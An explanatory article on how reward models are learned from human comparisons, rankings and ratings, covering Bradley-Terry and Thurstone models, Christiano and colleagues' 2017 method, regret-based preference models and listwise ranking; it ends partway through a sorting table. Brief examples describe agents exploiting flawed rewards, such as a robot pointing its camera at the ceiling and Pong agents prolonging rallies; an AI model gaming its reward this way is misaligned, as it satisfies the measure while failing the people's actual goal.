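# Learning reward models from human comparisons, rankings and ratings

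## What a reward model is and how human judgements train it

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that gives a numerical score to an AI system's behaviour. Developers use the scores to train the system so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It became widely known through chatbots, whose makers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

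In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and earns a reward, which is a single number. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour or a whole run. Some methods discount later rewards, shrinking them by a fixed factor per step before adding them up. A segment, or clip, is a short stretch of behaviour recorded as a sequence of observations and actions.

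### Why people learn a reward instead of writing one

In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it is unclear how to define "clean" in those terms. If a programmer subtracted a point for every dark pixel in the camera image, the robot could earn a high return by pointing the camera at the ceiling.

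Demonstrations are one way round the problem, because a program can imitate a person or infer a reward from what the person does. This fails when people cannot perform the task themselves, such as controlling a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. A person could instead watch the robot and give every reward directly, but Christiano and colleagues pointed out that this would be impractical because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, people judge only a small sample of the behaviour. The model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions supply the reward for the rest.

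The same reasoning applies to language. The language model is the policy. It receives a prompt, such as a question, and produces an answer, which takes the place of the clip used in robotics and games. Scoring is simpler because an answer usually gets one score for the whole text, whereas a clip earns a reward at every step and the reward model's scores for the steps add up to a return. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, describes the usual way to build the reward model. A small layer attached to a language model reads the model's internal state at the last word of the answer and outputs a single number.

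Lambert also writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook that accompanies the course, that it is "far easier" to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. The drawback, as he observes in *Lecture 8*, is that a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the judges' taste.

### Four formats of judgement

Suppose a robot arm is supposed to wipe a table, and a person watches three clips of it. In clip A the arm wipes half the table and stops. In clip B it hovers and touches nothing. In clip C it knocks a cup to the floor. The person can record an opinion in four ways.

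| Format | Question to the person | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of A and B is better? | A |
| Graded comparison | Which of A and B is better, and by how much? | A, much better |
| Ranking | What is the order of all three, from worst to best? | C, B, A |
| Rating | Is this one clip bad, neutral or good? | A neutral, B bad, C bad |

The ranking puts B above C, but the ratings don't distinguish them because both clips are rated "bad". The ratings show that even the best of the three clips is only neutral, which a ranking alone cannot show.

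Graded comparisons of language model answers often use a Likert scale. On a five-point version, 1 means that answer A is much better, 3 is a tie and 5 means that answer B is much better. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. A rating and a graded comparison can both be recorded as a number from 1 to 5, so telling them apart requires knowing which question the person answered. The word "ranking" also varies in meaning, and Lambert uses it for any relative judgement, including a comparison of two answers.

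### From a choice to a probability

Training needs a formula that links the scores to the choices people make. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the returns that the reward model gives to two clips, or for its scores for two answers. The chance that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}} = \sigma(R_1-R_2).$$

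Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the two scores are equal. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

The formula follows from assuming that each item has a true score, that a person perceives this score with some noise, and that they choose whichever item seems better at that moment. They therefore prefer item 1 when $R_1 + \varepsilon_1 > R_2 + \varepsilon_2$, where the $\varepsilon$ terms are the noise. The formula's exact form depends on the distribution of the noise.

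Let each noise term follow, independently, a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that a Gumbel variable falls below $v$ is $e^{-e^{-v}}$. Suppose that the noisy score of item 1 comes out at some value $t$. Item 1 wins if the noisy score of item 2 is below $t$, which has probability $e^{-e^{-(t-R_2)}}$. Multiply this by the probability density of $t$, add up over all values of $t$, and substitute $z = e^{-t}$:

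$$P(1 \succ 2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(t-R_1)}\,e^{-e^{-(t-R_1)}}\,e^{-e^{-(t-R_2)}}\,dt = \int_0^\infty e^{R_1}\,e^{-z(e^{R_1}+e^{R_2})}\,dz = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) starts from the same integral for any number of items. The probability that one item is preferred to all the others is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the items' scores.

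Lurkin gives the standard argument for Gumbel noise in *Binary choice*, a set of lecture slides on choice modelling. If the error is the largest of many small hidden influences, such as mood and experience, its distribution approaches a Gumbel distribution. The argument is not very compelling for human judges, because their errors might just as well add up, and sums of many small errors approach a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

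The psychologist Louis Thurstone had built a model on the normal distribution a quarter of a century before Bradley and Terry. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that the same person, shown the same two specimens of handwriting on different days, does not always choose the same one. He treated the perceived excellence of each specimen as a quantity that fluctuates around a typical value. In the simplest case, in which all specimens fluctuate equally and independently, the probability becomes

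$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{R_1-R_2}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each item and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

In practice the two models give similar probabilities. The difference of two Gumbel variables has a standard deviation of about 1.81. If Thurstone's normal noise has the same spread, a score gap of 1.0 gives the better item a 70.9% chance of winning, against 73.1% under Bradley-Terry. The models differ proportionally more in the tails. At a gap of 5.0, the worse item wins about 0.7% of the time under Bradley-Terry and 0.3% under Thurstone. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) attributes the popularity of the logistic form to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

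The noise in comparisons can come from one person wavering or from differences between people. Thurstone modelled a single observer who wavers. Sun and colleagues assume that each annotator judges consistently, with a personal bias towards or against each answer, so the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) combines the two by giving each annotator separate true scores and adding Gumbel noise, then fits one reward function to everyone's answers together. The distinction matters when people have reasons for disagreeing. Thurstone thought it safe to extend his model to a group only if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about the specimens. If half the annotators want short answers and half want long ones, the fitted score treats their division of opinion as wavering about a single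 quality.

Both models also assume that preferences are transitive. If A beats B 73.1% of the time, and B beats C equally often, each pair has a Bradley-Terry score gap of 1.0. A's score is then 2.0 above C's, so the model predicts that A beats C 88.1% of the time. No assignment of scores can represent a majority that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Training on one judgement

Take two clips to which the reward model currently gives returns of 2.0 and 1.0. The predicted chance that a person chooses the first is $\sigma(1.0) = 0.731$. The training procedure then looks at the actual choice and computes the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice:

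- if the person chose the first clip, the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$;
- if the person chose the second clip, the loss is $-\ln 0.269 = 1.313$.

An optimiser adjusts the network to lower the loss, which widens the gap between the returns when the person agrees with the model and narrows it when the person disagrees. Disagreement has a stronger effect on the gap, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap has a size of 0.731 when the person disagrees and 0.269 when the person agrees.

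When many people judge the same pair, the share who choose each clip determines the best-fitting gap between the two rewards. If 73 out of 100 people choose the first clip, the total loss is lowest when the gap is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 0.99. If all 100 choose it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, without reaching a minimum. Developers therefore need to limit how closely the model fits the data, and Lambert notes that they typically train on the comparisons for only one pass.

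Real data sets seldom contain repeated judgements of the same pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. Its data covered 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average, enough to estimate a separate score for each one. In a typical reward-modelling data set, each answer appears in one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as answers, too few to estimate a separate score for each answer. A neural network can still learn from such data because it computes scores from features of the text, so a judgement about one answer shifts the scores of all answers with similar features. It can therefore also score answers that nobody has judged.

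### What comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to both leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, returns of 2.0 and 1.0 give a probability of 0.731 that the first clip is preferred, and so do returns of −7.0 and −8.0. Comparison data therefore cannot show whether both clips are good or both are terrible, however many comparisons people make. Lambert makes the same point about language models, where the chosen answer is better than the alternative shown but both may be wrong.

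The spread of the noise sets the unit of the score scale. Multiplying the scores and the noise by the same factor would not change any choice, as Lurkin shows, so modellers fix the spread by convention. A gap of 1.0 between two scores then means that people prefer the higher-scoring option 73.1% of the time, whatever the task.

For language models, comparisons leave more than a single constant undetermined. People normally compare answers to the same prompt, so a separate constant could be added to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction about which answer people prefer. Scores for different prompts are related only because the network tends to treat similar texts alike. This ambiguity matters little when a developer wants the best of several answers to one prompt, but much more when someone wants a score threshold below which the system should refuse to answer.

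In robotics and games, the constant can affect the policy as well. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding 0.1 to the reward at each step raises both returns equally, so the comparison doesn't change. But if the agent can end a run early, the added reward makes long runs more attractive, and subtracting 0.1 per step would make them less attractive. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero, partly because the comparisons don't determine what the average should be.

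Ratings can provide the fixed reference point that comparisons lack, because a person who calls both clips "bad" judges each against a standard outside the pair. This works only to the extent that "bad" means the same thing to different people and on different days.

### Three meanings of "classification"

In machine learning, classification means predicting which of several categories something belongs to. Writers on reward models use the word for three different tasks.

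**Predicting the winner of a pair.** A pair classifier takes two items and predicts which one is preferred, so its categories are "first" and "second". The Bradley-Terry training just described produces a classifier of this kind, and Lambert's lecture describes the reward model as "learning to classify" the preferred answer.

**Predicting from one item alone whether it won.** Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, one labelled "won" and one labelled "lost", and train an ordinary classifier on each item without its opponent. They use the classifier's raw output, before it is converted into a probability, as the reward. This fixes the constant according to how often items win. However, an answer that beat a terrible rival gets the same label as one that beat an excellent rival, so the output still doesn't show when both answers were bad.

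Some reward models predict the rating class of a single item, choosing from the classes that people used, such as bad, neutral and good. Lambert describes reward models for mathematical reasoning that label each step of a solution as incorrect, neutral or correct. *Rating-based reinforcement learning* (2023) applies the same principle to clips.

A model can learn from ratings by classification or by regression, which means predicting the number itself with the smallest squared error. The format of the judgement and the training loss are separate choices, and developers often convert judgements from one format to another before training. Users of UltraFeedback, a data set of rated answers, turned it into comparison data by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. Anthropic collected comparisons graded on an eight-point scale, then reduced each to a plain winner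 and loser. In both cases the loss was that of a pair classifier, although the raters had answered quite different questions.

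## Christiano and colleagues, 2017: a classifier over pairs of clips

Most later work on reward models starts from a method that Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's comparisons of short clips of the agents' behavior. They trained the reward model and the policy, both neural networks, at the same time.

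### Earlier work on comparisons

Learning from an expert's comparisons was already several years old by 2017. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) described one method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. A robot demonstrates a policy, and an expert ranks the demonstration against others. The program fits an estimate of the return to the rankings, uses it to build new policies to demonstrate, and repeats the process. They tried this on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

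A year later, in *APRIL* (2012), the same authors tried to reduce the number of rankings. They had swarm robotics in mind, where an expert can recognise good collective behaviour without knowing what reward each robot should earn. The expert compared each new run with the best run so far. The program described a run by the fraction of time $u_k$ that the robot spent in each of a set of sensor and motor states, and scored the run with a weighted sum,

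$$J(u) = \sum_k w_k u_k.$$

It looked for weights that scored the preferred run higher by at least a fixed margin in every pair, with a penalty for each pair that fell short. From a couple of dozen rankings, it learned a competent policy on two small test problems: an underpowered car that has to climb a hill and a simulated cancer treatment.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli introduced comparisons of short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also in 2012. They argued that an expert can take in a pair of short demonstrations more easily than two whole runs. Both clips in a pair began from the same state, and most lasted ten steps. The "expert" was a program rather than a person. It held a target policy and tended to prefer the clip closer to what that policy would have done, with normally distributed noise as in Thurstone's model. One of their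 methods for choosing queries sampled two policies that fitted the answers so far and picked a starting state from which the two behaved differently.

The comparison of clips therefore predates Christiano and colleagues, who made it work with real people who had no expertise, with clips that began from different states, and with neural networks that could learn a reward from raw game images. They describe the features in the earlier work as hand-coded, but that is not quite right for *APRIL*, where a clustering algorithm built them from the robot's sensor readings. Those scores were still linear in the features, and the tasks were small. Compared with the studies that ranked whole runs, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time, because judging a clip takes only seconds.

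### How the algorithm works

Three processes run side by side, and none waits for the others to finish:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. An optimiser fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

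As the policy improves, people see new kinds of behaviour, and their answers change the reward that the policy is trained to maximise. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods for the first process because these methods work well when the reward changes. They adjust the policy's parameters in small steps that raise the expected return.

The clips last between one and two seconds. In the robot tasks they cover 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot, and in the Atari games 25 steps. The person can give four answers: the left clip is better, the right clip is better, the two are tied, or "can't tell". The program discards a pair if the answer is "can't tell". For the others it records two weights, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, which are 1 and 0 if the first clip won, 0 and 1 if the second won, and one half each for a tie. The returns of the two clips, without discounting,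 go into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the two weights enter the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\big].$$

When a person calls two clips tied, training moves the model's returns for them closer together. If the model gives the clips returns of 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is the average of 0.313 and 1.313, or 0.813. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.693 when the returns are equal.

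A person compares whole clips, but the policy needs a reward at every step. A single comparison doesn't show which step led to the preference, because adding 0.1 to the reward of any step in the winning clip lowers the loss by the same amount. The network can learn which steps matter only because similar steps appear in many clips, some winning and some losing.

Christiano and colleagues added several refinements to this basic scheme.

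Christiano and colleagues train an ensemble of three reward models. Each is trained on its own sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the full data set. They rescale each model's output separately and use the average as the reward.

For each model, Christiano and colleagues hold out $1/e$ of the comparisons, about 37%, to check for overfitting. Drawing $n$ times with replacement from $n$ items misses about the same share on average for large $n$, because the chance of never picking a given item is $(1-1/n)^n$, which approaches $1/e$. They penalise large network weights and adjust the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

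**Random answers.** Christiano and colleagues assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time. If the plain formula gives a probability $P$, the adjusted one gives $0.9P + 0.05$, which changes the 0.731 in the background example to 0.708. Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap between the clips' returns grows, but people occasionally press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. The adjustment also reduces the loss from such mistakes. If the returns differ by 10 and the person accidentally picks the worse clip, the loss is 10.0 under the plain formula and 3.0 under the adjusted one.

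**Choosing the pairs.** The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show. Each of the three models predicts the probability that the first clip in a pair will be preferred, and the program shows the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would put a pair near the top of the list, whereas three predictions of 0.5 would put it at the bottom. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and would rather have chosen pairs by the expected value of the information in the answer.

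In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons use clips from an untrained policy. The rate of new comparisons then falls in proportion to $1/(T + 2{,}000{,}000)$, where $T$ is the number of frames so far, so it has halved after two million frames. The reward model needs many comparisons early on, but also some later, when the policy reaches situations that the first clips did not contain.

Christiano and colleagues also altered the environments to keep them from revealing information about the task. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. In the standard versions of several robot tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is important, so they replaced these endings with a penalty in the true reward. Because every run then has the same length, the constant that comparisons leave undetermined can no longer push the policy toward longer or shorter runs.

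### Results with people and with a simulated labeller

Most of the tasks had a known reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its success. They compared agents trained on human judgements with agents trained on the choices of a simulated labeller, which always picked the clip with the higher true return, and with agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Three further behaviours had no reward function, so the researchers could judge the results only by watching them.

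| Task | Human comparisons | Who judged | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors; an author for two tasks | True reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | True reward |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Authors | Watching |
| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Authors | Watching |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Authors | Watching |

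On the robot tasks, 700 simulated comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, and 1,400 did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave better guidance because it assigned positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human comparisons did considerably better than simulated ones. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved more useful than the similar bonus in the hand-written reward.

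The Atari games were harder. Agents trained on simulated comparisons matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong. They approached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it in Space Invaders and Breakout, although they improved a good deal. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did as well as those trained on simulated ones, or slightly worse. They failed in Qbert, never getting past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, they beat ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom discovers the reward for doing so, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

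The description of these Atari experiments appears to contain a mistake. It first gives the number of simulated comparisons as 350, 700 or 1,400, the same numbers as for the robots, but the true numbers were almost certainly in the thousands. A few lines later, the same passage reports results for BeamRider and Pong "with only 3,300 such labels". It also equates human comparisons with simulated data "that has 40% fewer labels", and 3,300 is 40% fewer than the 5,500 used in the later Atari tests.

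People took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The 5,500 pairs of Atari clips contain 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the 50 million steps in a training run. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. They concluded that reducing the number of questions would bring little further benefit, though later researchers found ways to reduce it.

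The evidence on human judgement is limited despite the number of tasks, because each curve for human comparisons comes from a single run. The simulated results average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Learned rewards also made training less stable, so some of the differences between people and the simulated labeller may be due to chance. The reward model and the policy learned together, so a high score shows that they worked as a pair. Retraining tests are needed to show whether the finished reward model could train a new policy from scratch.

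### What happened when they removed each part

Christiano and colleagues then ran ablations, changing one part of the method at a time and training again. These all used the simulated labeller, with 700 comparisons on the robot tasks and about 5,500 on Atari.

Asking all the questions at the start worked badly because the early clips show only what an untrained policy does. The reward model then learns only part of the true reward, and a policy that maximises this part can behave strangely. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements.

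Picking the pairs of clips on which the ensemble disagreed was one of the more elaborate parts of the method, but the evidence that it helped was mixed. Picking pairs at random sometimes worked better.

The researchers tested using one reward model instead of three. In this test they chose questions at random, since with a single model there was no disagreement between models to guide the choice. They plotted the results but did not discuss them.

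Christiano and colleagues also removed the penalty on large weights. The only remaining protection against overfitting was dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training. They again gave the curves without comment.

On the robot tasks, comparisons of single steps were much less useful than comparisons of clips, and matching the original results would have taken many more of them. A longer clip gave more information per question but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a short clip, and beyond that the time they took grew in proportion to its length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this proportional growth held.

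In one test, the simulated labeller reported each clip's true total reward instead of comparing clips, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict that total by regression. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. On Atari, the two approaches gave significantly different results on particular games, but neither was consistently better.

The robot result is surprising at first, because the true totals of two clips contain more information than a comparison, which can be worked out from them. Christiano and colleagues attribute the result to the scale of the rewards, which varies a great deal in these tasks. Suppose some clips have totals near 500 and others near 5. An error of 10% on a large total adds 2,500 to the squared error, while predicting 1 instead of 5 adds only 16. Training a regression model then mostly reduces errors on the large totals, and the model may barely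 distinguish clips at the low end, where an untrained policy starts. A comparison depends only on the gap between the two totals, and once the model predicts the right order with a wide gap, training on that pair can reduce the loss only slightly further.

The Atari result fits this explanation. The researchers clipped the game rewards to between −1 and 1, so the model had to predict little more than whether a reward was positive or negative. This removed the scale problem, and comparisons no longer had a consistent advantage. But games and robots differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not report a test in which they first put the robot rewards on a common scale.

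People gave no ratings in any of these experiments. The researchers chose comparisons because they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores", but they based this on their experience building the system and gave no measurements. The ablation shows that a classifier trained on perfect comparisons can beat a regression trained on perfect totals. But a person who rates a clip as bad, neutral or good makes different mistakes from a program that reports an exact total, and a three-class rating would not have the same problem of scale.

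### Do people judge by summed reward?

The loss function depends on the assumption that, apart from noise, people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Christiano and colleagues instructed their contractors to judge in roughly this way. "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", they wrote, and they told the people judging Atari clips to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. For Reacher, in which a robot arm should stay close to a target, they told contractors that being near for a while and then far was worse than staying at a middling distance throughout.

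Without such instructions, people may also consider where a clip is heading. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. Let $V(s)$ be the value of a state $s$, the highest return that an agent could expect from there on. If every action has a predictable result, a clip that starts in state $s_0$, ends in state $s_k$ and has return $R$ has the regret

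$$\text{regret} = V(s_0) - \big(R + V(s_k)\big).$$

A clip made up of the best possible actions has zero regret, and any other clip has positive regret. The probability of preferring clip 1 is then $\sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)$, which keeps the logistic function and changes only its input.

Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In clip A, the car drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before a bad crash. In clip B, the car starts in danger of a crash but escapes with a scrape. The calculation below uses invented rewards of −5 for a scrape and −100 for a crash.

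| | Clip A: heading for the wall | Clip B: escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first state | 0 | −5 |
| Return during the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Value of the last state | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

Nothing bad happens within clip A, so a person who judges by summed reward prefers it with probability $\sigma(5)$, or 99.3%. A person who judges by regret is practically certain to prefer clip B. The two models also make different predictions in any task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a return of −2, so only the regret model predicts a preference for the steps towards the goal.

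When outcomes depend on luck, Knox and colleagues define regret by the expected result of each action, so buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training and the question's wording influence which one people judge.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a game about a van making deliveries on a ten-by-ten grid. They explained the rewards as sums of money and let people drive the van before asking them to compare clips. After removing those who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57% and 54% for the answer people chose. Neither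 model is good at predicting single answers, although the data included ties, each of which has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people still tended to prefer the clip whose state had improved more, which summed reward cannot explain.

Policies trained on rewards learned from these judgements showed a similar pattern. When the researchers split the data into small sets of between about 18 and 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, and the regret model usually did slightly better. The researchers had collected a second batch of clips only to help the summed-reward model, and without that batch its policies drove worse than random ones.

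Regret is harder to use, however. The program needs the value of each state under the reward it is still learning, so in principle it must solve the whole task again every time the reward changes. Knox and colleagues avoided this with an approximation that worked for one small grid and a reward with six components. Doing the same for an Atari game would take much more work. The model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is least likely in tasks they cannot do themselves.

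Knox and colleagues also proved that comparisons by summed reward can leave the best policy undetermined even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning $w$. It should gamble if $w$ is above 10. But a person who ranks clips by summed reward without error will put winning first, the safe option second and losing third whether $w$ is 9 or 11, so the rankings cannot show whether the gamble is worth taking. Noise in the answers would help, because how often people choose one clip over another is a clue to the size of the gap in reward. A person who judges by regret would reveal the answer even without noise, by preferring both outcomes of the gamble to the safe option if $w$ is 11 and the safe option to both if $w$ is 9.

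Christiano and colleagues' simulated labeller also never made mistakes, so this proof applies to their main experiments. Their agents still learned most of the tasks. The proof shows that comparisons can fail in this way, but not how often they do.

The 2017 method may work even if people judged clips by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a developer treats regret-based choices as if they came from summed reward. The regret of a clip is a sum over its steps, so the reward model would learn the negative of each step's regret, known as the optimal advantage. This is zero for the best action in a state and below zero for every other action. A policy that maximises the sum of these advantages still chooses the best actions if all runs have the same length, as they did in 2017. In tasks where runs can end early, the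 undetermined constant could still lead the policy to choose worse actions.

How people judge clips also depends on what researchers show, teach and ask them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the delivery game to test whether they could push people towards one model or the other. Showing people the return or regret of each clip, or teaching them to calculate it, moved their answers towards that measure. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a significant shift towards summed reward, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret. This last experiment had only nine people in each group.

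These findings suggest that the 2017 instructions, by emphasizing events within the clip, led the contractors to judge more by summed reward than the workers in the delivery game did. But judging by summed reward does not guarantee a better reward model. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge this way, the answers fitted the summed-reward model well, but the rewards learned from them led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to the kind of missing information that Knox and colleagues had proved possible.

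Other models lie between summed reward and regret. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) adds an estimate of the return after a clip's last state to the return of the clip itself. In the car example this gives −100 for clip A and −5 for clip B, so the person again prefers the escape. Unlike regret, this total leaves out the value of the first state, so a clip that starts and ends in a comfortable position can score higher than a skilful rescue. *SP3O* (2026) also counts future reward, but assumes only that people understand how events will unfold under the policy they are watching, not what the best possible policy would do.

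For language models, most of this disagreement disappears. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that developers usually treat a whole answer as a single step, so there is nothing afterwards for a person to anticipate. The choice of model would matter again for long conversations or agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

### When no single score fits

The summed-reward and regret models both give each clip one number and treat whatever that number doesn't explain in people's choices as noise. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, examines what happens if people notice the difference between two items more easily in some pairs than in others.

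The analysis uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the first item wins divided by the chance that it loses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores. Xing replaces this with

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that a person would find after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention that the pair receives, and $\eta$ is a habit that has nothing to do with quality, such as favouring the first item shown. If $\beta$ is zero, the answer contains no information about quality.

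If every pair gets the same attention and there are no such habits, the scores are only rescaled and their order is correct. If attention varies, there may be no set of scores that fits. Xing proves that fitting scores exist exactly when the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. For three items, the log-odds of A against B, B against C, and C against A must add up to zero, as they do in the ordinary Bradley-Terry case because the three score differences cancel.

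In Xing's example, A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. People easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages are subtle. At one strength of attention that Xing considers, the judgements come out as follows:

| Pair | Difference in quality | Attention $\beta$ | Log-odds | Better item wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
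| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88.1% |

The majority is right about every pair, but the log-odds around the loop add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 instead of 0, so no Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these percentages. If people judge the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because it beat C so decisively, even though most people preferred A to B. Collecting more judgements of the same kind would make the scores more certain without correcting the order.

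A nearly even vote can therefore mean that two items are about equally good, or that people missed an important difference. Xing shows that one cannot tell which from choices alone. Low attention also makes each comparison less informative. When the signal is weak, the minimum number of comparisons needed to establish which of two items is better grows as $1/\beta^2$, so halving attention roughly quadruples that number.

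Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena. Excluding ties and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 decisive votes, the data contained 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots. Scores cannot represent about 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% on average, and a share as large as 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The misfit is real but small. Inattention may not be its cause, because the votes combine many users and kinds of question, and groups with different tastes can also create loops.

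Nobody has run this test on the comparisons from 2017, but people's attention may have varied between pairs, because they spent a few seconds on each and some games were much harder to follow than others. The assumption that 10% of answers are random doesn't correct for this, because it applies the same error rate to every pair. The "can't tell" button removes pairs that people know they cannot judge, but if they overlook something and call the clips tied, the reward model learns that the clips are equally good.

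## LiRE, 2024: ranked lists of clips

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) described LiRE, a way to build rankings of clips from ordinary comparisons. A ranking puts all the clips in a single order, whereas judgments of separate pairs, like those Christiano and colleagues collected, don't show how the clips in one pair compare with those in another. LiRE is meant for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot try out new actions.

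### Sorting 16 clips

Suppose that a person compares clips without mistakes or ties, and a program keeps a list of clips in order from worst to best. To place a new clip, the program shows it to the person beside the middle clip of the list. If the new clip is better, it belongs in the upper half, so the program next shows it beside the middle clip of that half, and so on until one position remains. This procedure is binary insertion, and for 16 clips it needs at most 49 comparisons:

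| Clips to place | Comparisons per clip, at most | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 |
| 2nd | 1 | 1 |
| 3rd and 4th | 2 | 4 |
| 5th to 8th | 3 | 12 |
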